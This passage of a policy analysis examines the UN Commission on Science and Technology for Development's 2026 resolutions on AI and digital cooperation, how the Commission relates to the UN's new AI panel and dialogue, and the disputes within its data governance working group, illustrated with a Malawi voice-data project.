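Some of the 2026 wording must be new because it refers to events after July 2025. The General Assembly set up the UN's new AI bodies in August 2025 and finished its WSIS review that December, so ECOSOC could not have welcomed either in July. The STI resolution's welcome for the 2026 AI theme must also be new, as must its remark on AI and the environment, which appears alongside a climate resolution from December. The only operative mention of AI in that resolution is new too, because it refers to a panel held in April 2026. All these additions either acknowledge the UN's own work or restate a concern, and none gives governments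 a new task on AI.

The larger change was that the resolutions got shorter. Cancio (2025) quoted paragraphs 132 and 133 of the 2025 WSIS resolution in *By consensus?*, a post on an internet governance mailing list, whereas the 2026 resolution has only 77 paragraphs. Zhang told ECOSOC that streamlining the resolutions had made the Commission "more action oriented". The new WSIS text does set firmer deadlines for UN agencies, several of which must report to the Commission in 2027. Governments also shortened the STI text, though by less. In 2025 ECOSOC called the Commission both the UN's "torch-bearer" and its "focal point" for science and technology, but the 2026 text keeps only "focal point".

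### A WSIS resolution every two years

Paragraph 77 of the WSIS resolution introduces a two-year cycle from 2028, "unless otherwise agreed". It does not change the schedule for the STI resolution.

There is a good case for the longer cycle, because delegates spend less time on old wording and UN agencies have more time to carry out one set of instructions before they receive another. But the Commission's most detailed text on AI will probably stay unchanged until mid-2028. Paragraph 24 is general enough to remain relevant until then, since countries will still need models, data and computing power. A new problem would be harder to address. Governments could raise it in the annual STI resolution, but that text has the least room for AI.

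The timing is also awkward because several reports are due at the April 2027 session, but governments will not reopen the WSIS resolution to act on them until a year later unless they agree otherwise. The reports include road maps with measurable targets for the WSIS action lines and a review of how the UN measures digital development. The review could be useful for AI because CSTD's draft asked for measures that "go beyond access and connectivity" and show who takes part in the digital economy and who has influence in it. Counting internet users cannot show whether a country can adapt an AI model.

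### Money and programmes

Neither resolution sets aside any money for AI. The WSIS text calls on governments, development banks and companies to develop ways of financing digital access, mainly to get more people online and improve connections, but it gives no amounts. Neither text mentions the Secretary-General's 2025 report on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building.

The main step on finance is a task force led by the International Telecommunication Union, with members from the UN agencies that work on digital matters. It has to assess the gaps in funding for digital development and bring "concrete recommendations" to the Commission in 2027. Governments also invited it to monitor financial commitments, which could prove more useful than another set of proposals because it would show who had promised money and whether they had paid. But the task force has no fund of its own, and its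 instructions do not mention AI or computing power, so a report about broadband alone would satisfy them.

The resolution calls the task force "internal". In its *Statement to the UN General Assembly WSIS+20 High-Level Meeting* (2025), the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, had asked for governments, financial institutions and all other interested groups to take part, with meetings held alongside the main WSIS events. The resolution tells the task force to build on the work of development banks and companies but gives them no seats on it. This matters because the banks and companies have the money and are more likely to back a plan they helped write.

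UNCTAD has an established programme of policy reviews, in which it studies a country's innovation system at the government's request and advises on how to make science and technology part of its development plans. A review could help a ministry decide whether to spend first on data, training or computing power, which the secretariat's list of recommendations does not do. The secretariat suggested using reviews to support open science and AI strategies. In the STI resolution, ECOSOC encourages UNCTAD to "seek funding proactively" for more reviews and asks governments to contribute money and expertise "on a voluntary basis", so the number of countries that get this help will depend on donors.

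The Commission also heard about two projects that had already produced results. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 4* (2026) lists presentations on science and technology parks in Ghana, Mozambique, Uzbekistan and Mongolia, and on CropWatch, a satellite system for monitoring crops. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed CropWatch, and UNCTAD runs a programme that helps other countries use it. A Chinese scientist presented the programme's results for 2021 to 2025, and an official from Nigeria's space agency described its results in Nigeria.

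CropWatch is an example of technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. A public institute in one country chose to share a working system and helped others learn to use it. This is a better model for most AI projects than a general call to share, because it starts with a definite task and a partner who has agreed to help. One weakness, which worries Brazil, is that the provider decides what to offer and for how long. CSTD's report says that the projects "demonstrated the impact of technical assistance", but it gives no figures for costs, users or harvests, which governments would need before deciding on something similar for AI.

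## What is the Commission's role beside the UN's other AI bodies?

The Commission has a small part in the UN's work on governing AI. In 2025 the General Assembly gave the two main tasks, assessing the evidence and hosting the debate, to new bodies. The Commission reviews progress on the outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and helps follow up on the Global Digital Compact. Its best chance of influencing AI is through data, because it runs the UN working group drafting recommendations on data governance. That group is behind schedule, and its members have disagreed from the start about whether it should propose common principles.

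### Who does what

In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules, and both leave out military uses of AI.

| Body | Who takes part | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year |
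| Global Dialogue | Governments and other interested groups | Discusses AI governance once a year, first in Geneva in July 2026 |
| The Commission | 43 governments | Reviews WSIS, helps to follow up the Compact and advises ECOSOC on STI |
| Data Governance Working Group | 27 states and 27 non-state members | Drafts recommendations on data governance for the General Assembly |

Some of the new bodies' 2026 work bears directly on development. The Panel's preliminary report put 90 per cent of the world's AI-specific computing capacity in two countries, according to *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026), a submission from South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The Commission could use this figure, because the secretariat's February advice to developing countries had not covered computing power.

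*UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs made interoperability, the ability of different countries' rules and systems to work together, a central theme of their summary. Schoemaker, who heads digital technology work at a UN University research centre, also describes a UN capacity-building network, with centres nominated in more than twenty countries, and a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI. The fund could matter most to the Commission because it could pay for some of the AI partnerships that the WSIS resolution encourages.

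### How the bodies connect

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, briefed the Commission during its AI debate on 20 April 2026. The Commission also lists a briefing by Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union and helps run the Dialogue's secretariat, and a statement on the Panel's plans by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. The Dialogue was less than three months away, so delegates could tell its organisers what they wanted from it.

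The formal link is weaker. In paragraph 55 of the WSIS resolution, ECOSOC welcomes the Panel and the Dialogue as platforms for "evidence-based assessments and international cooperation", but does not ask either body to report to the Commission. Governments could have included such a request, since in paragraph 66 ECOSOC asks the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, to report to the Commission. They may have chosen not to because the General Assembly had set up the two AI bodies less than a year earlier, with their own reporting arrangements.

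In December 2025 the General Assembly asked the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), a network of UN agencies that work on digital matters, to draw up a joint road map connecting WSIS with the Compact. The agencies wanted it to prevent duplication and set out a timeline up to the Compact's review in 2027 (UNGIS, 2026). They began in February and had to submit the text a month before the Commission's April session.

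Delegates welcomed this first version but asked for more detail. The WSIS resolution calls for annual updates with timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets. UNCTAD, the Commission's secretariat, chaired UNGIS in 2026 and so helped to prepare the plan that the Commission then reviewed. This should make coordination easier, but delegates will have to get a critical view of the plan from someone other than the secretariat.

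### Duplication, gaps and the 2027 review

Governments worry that these bodies will repeat one another's work, and in the WSIS resolution they call for "avoiding duplication of resources and decision-making processes". In response, UN agencies match each Compact commitment with an existing WSIS body or activity, so that nobody has to create a new one. They also planned to hold the annual WSIS Forum alongside the Dialogue in July 2026, which would save small delegations a second trip.

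These measures will reduce duplicate programmes more than duplicate debates. A government can now discuss the AI divide at the Commission, the Dialogue, the WSIS Forum and the General Assembly in one year. Schoemaker points out that some governments lack the experts to follow a technical negotiation or the money to send anyone.

The gaps between the bodies look more serious than the overlaps. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group, warned during the WSIS review that there were no clear "feedback loops" between WSIS and the newer initiatives on AI and data. The 2026 resolution only partly fixes this. For example, neither the Panel nor the Commission has to find computing power for a country that lacks it.

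The Compact's review could change these arrangements. The President of the General Assembly will appoint co-facilitators to run the review, and Schoemaker argues that its scope will matter more than any vote. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's paragraphs, while a wide one would also cover arrangements outside the UN, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body of 29 members that started work in Shanghai in July 2026.

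Schoemaker has a good argument for a wide review, even if someone who works for the UN might be expected to favour one. The argument is that each outside group chooses its own members and gives everyone else no say. Even a narrow review would cover the Commission's working group on data, because the Compact created that group. A wide review could also settle whether the Panel should report to the Commission and what happens to the working group once it has finished.

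### The working group on data

In paragraph 48 of the Compact, governments asked the Commission to set up a group for dialogue on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". They encouraged the group to recommend "equitable and interoperable" arrangements and report to the General Assembly no later than its eighty-first session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027.

The 27 state members include China, India, Brazil, Germany and the United States. The American seat matters more now that the United States is about to lose its vote in the Commission. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* lists the non-state members as eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from academia and four from the technical community. Half the members therefore do not represent governments, which is rare in a UN negotiation.

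The group divided its work into four tracks, taken from the Compact, and put one state member and one non-state member in charge of each:

- **Principles.** Tanzania and an engineer from the retailer Zalando lead this track. Contributors identified trade-offs such as openness against privacy, and national control against free movement of data.
- **Interoperability.** The leaders are Indonesia and the Open Knowledge Foundation. Contributors wanted systems to work together but feared that this could weaken data protection and strengthen dominant companies.
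- **Sharing the benefits of data.** Brazil and a member from the consultancy APCO lead the work. Contributors counted social, cultural and environmental benefits as well as money, and asked for more research on who gains.
- **Data flows, including across borders.** Ecuador and the computer scientist Wendy Hall are in charge. Contributors reported that developing countries face a patchwork of rules and have little bargaining power.

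Kah (2025) reports in *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance* that 64 members and observers had sent in material by November 2025.

### The dispute over scope

The main disagreement came up at the first meeting, in May 2025. The United States said that data governance belongs to each state and that the group should share information and build capacity, not write universal principles. It also refused to reaffirm the Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria wanted to keep the Compact's language on the goals, equity and inclusion. The Gambia and some civil society members wanted to go further and name remedies for unequal power, according to CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025).

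Anthony Wong, another participant, argued on legal grounds that the group could not amend the mandate because the General Assembly had already set it in paragraph 48. The members more or less followed this reasoning in July, when they adopted terms of reference that simply refer to the paragraph. This postponed the dispute, because paragraph 48 says the recommendations "may include" fundamental principles. The United States can still call the principles optional, and its opponents can still say that governments chose to list them.

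The American position has some merit. Countries already have very different data laws, and 54 members are unlikely to reconcile them. A group that compared the existing systems and helped new regulators learn from them might achieve more. But a company may be able to avoid one country's strict rules on personal data by training its AI system in a country with weaker ones. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, warns that training could move to wherever protection is weakest. A common minimum standard would reduce the incentive to move.

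The members also argued over how to record dissent. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the report to include differing views where members did not reach consensus. The United States wanted to require consensus for every published text, including summaries of dissent. This would have let any member block the record of a disagreement.

Under the rule they adopted, the group first tries to agree on a description of the differing views. If it cannot, the Chair writes a "Chair's note", which must be balanced and may not present either side as the majority or the minority. Members can comment on the note. The rule now prevents any member from hiding a dispute, but readers of the report won't be able to tell how many supporters each view had.

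### Who captures the value of data?

Anita Gurumurthy, who heads the Indian non-profit IT for Change and takes part in the group, thinks the tracks leave out the main question. She argues in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (2026) that people and public services in the Global South produce data that flows to a few firms in the North. These firms have the computing power and capital to turn it into AI systems, which they sell back to the countries the data came from.

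Gurumurthy thinks privacy law does not prevent this, because a community can lose even when each person in it consents to giving up their data. Gurumurthy therefore wants communities and nations, as well as individuals, to have rights over data. Gurumurthy also thinks states should be free to restrict data flows, for example by requiring companies to store data locally, and should keep the subject out of trade agreements.

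Canada and the International Chamber of Commerce take the opposite view in their submissions, which Gurumurthy summarises. Canada supports the free flow of data with privacy and security safeguards, and seeks trade agreements that prohibit requirements to store data locally. The Chamber says countries don't have to choose between data flows and national control, since they can recognise each other's rules. Canada concedes that large companies may gain first when rules become interoperable, because they can best afford the legal work.

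Gurumurthy is probably right about who profits, but the remedies are less convincing. Africa has well under one per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to the *Submission to the CSTD 30 Request for inputs* (2026) from ODET, the UN's digital technology office, so a local storage rule could leave an African hospital with few providers and high prices. Collective rights also carry a risk. Iran's submission describes collective data as a public right of the whole population, but in practice a government usually exercises such a right, and it could use the same data to watch its citizens. Gurumurthy also insists on individual rights, and any recommendation on collective rights would need to do the same.

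### One data set on its way into an AI model

AI is not in the group's formal mandate, but the zero draft of its report, the first full text for negotiation, acknowledges that AI systems depend on the quality and origin of data. The Malawi Voice Data Commons, one of ODET's examples, illustrates this dependence. It lets people report emergencies by voice on a basic mobile phone, free of charge, and speech recognition models trained in Malawi turn the calls into text for local responders. Almost no suitable recordings existed for training, so the project had to collect thousands.

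Suppose a foreign company asks to train a commercial voice assistant on those recordings. It would first need to know their provenance, meaning who collected them, under what conditions, and how they have been changed since. Without a record of this, nobody can later establish whether the company used the recordings or had permission to.

A speaker who agreed to help an emergency service has not necessarily agreed to help a company build a product. Individual consent may also not be enough when recordings contain knowledge that a community holds in common. Participants in an ODET consultation in Pretoria said such cases need the community's consent.

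A licence can then require users to accept these conditions. ODET describes a South African speech data set that African researchers can use for free, while others pay a fee that funds more local data collection. A similar licence would let Malawians earn something from the recordings while keeping them free for African researchers.

Recordings become much harder to control once training starts, because each one slightly changes the model's parameters and its effects mix with those of all the others. The company can delete the audio files, but their effects on the model remain, and the only sure remedy is usually to retrain it without them. The Malawi project limits this problem by keeping its long-term training recordings separate from emergency reports, which it typically deletes after use.

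Benefit sharing is also difficult because a share of the profits would be very hard to calculate. ODET notes that once a company has combined many data sets, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed to the result. The South African licence avoids this problem because users pay a fee when they access the data.

The South Centre points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with American authors and says that rightsholders in developing countries can't easily get similar remedies. But the case is a poor guide to what training data is worth. It concerned pirated books, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), and two California judges had found in 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use. A speech project in Malawi can't count on a court to award it payment, so it is better off setting its terms before it hands over the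 recordings.

The working group could help here without settling its argument over universal principles. A standard provenance record and a few model licences would be useful to small projects without lawyers, and a government that opposes common principles could still accept the record and licences as practical tools. The Global Partnership also wants recommendations on pay and conditions for workers who label training data, which would be harder to agree on.

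### A late report and a theme for 2027

The draft terms of reference from CSTD (2025) allowed for at most five meetings, with a report due to the Commission in April 2026 and to the General Assembly by 10 September. The group spent its first two meetings mainly on its terms of reference and work plan. Its first Chair, Péter Major of Hungary, then died in 2025. At the fifth meeting, in March 2026, members were still due to work on the report's structure and content, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). In April the Commission heard only an update from the new Chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil.

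UNCTAD called the sixth meeting, on 18 and 19 June, to discuss the zero draft and "consider the way forward", according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). It then scheduled a seventh for 8 and 9 September and an eighth for 4 and 5 November, both to continue preparing the progress report, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) and *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). The notices give no outcomes, but the two extra meetings suggest that members did not agree on the draft in June.

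The Commission has put the group's progress report on the agenda for its next session, from 19 to 23 April 2027. An item with almost the same title was on the 2026 agenda, and the Commission received an update, so the listing does not guarantee a finished report. If the group finishes by then, the General Assembly could still receive the report before its session ends in September 2027. In its WSIS resolution, ECOSOC asks the working group to report to the Assembly, while in its STI resolution it encourages the Commission to do so.

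The Commission will debate the same subject that week under its 2027 priority theme, "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship". The title resembles the wording that the Gambia and Gurumurthy had wanted in the group's terms of reference. UNCTAD scheduled the intersessional panel on the theme for 6 November 2026, the day after the group's eighth meeting, and the secretariat will write its usual report. Delegates may therefore have two sets of advice on data governance, one from UNCTAD's staff and one that governments, companies and civil society groups have spent two years negotiating.
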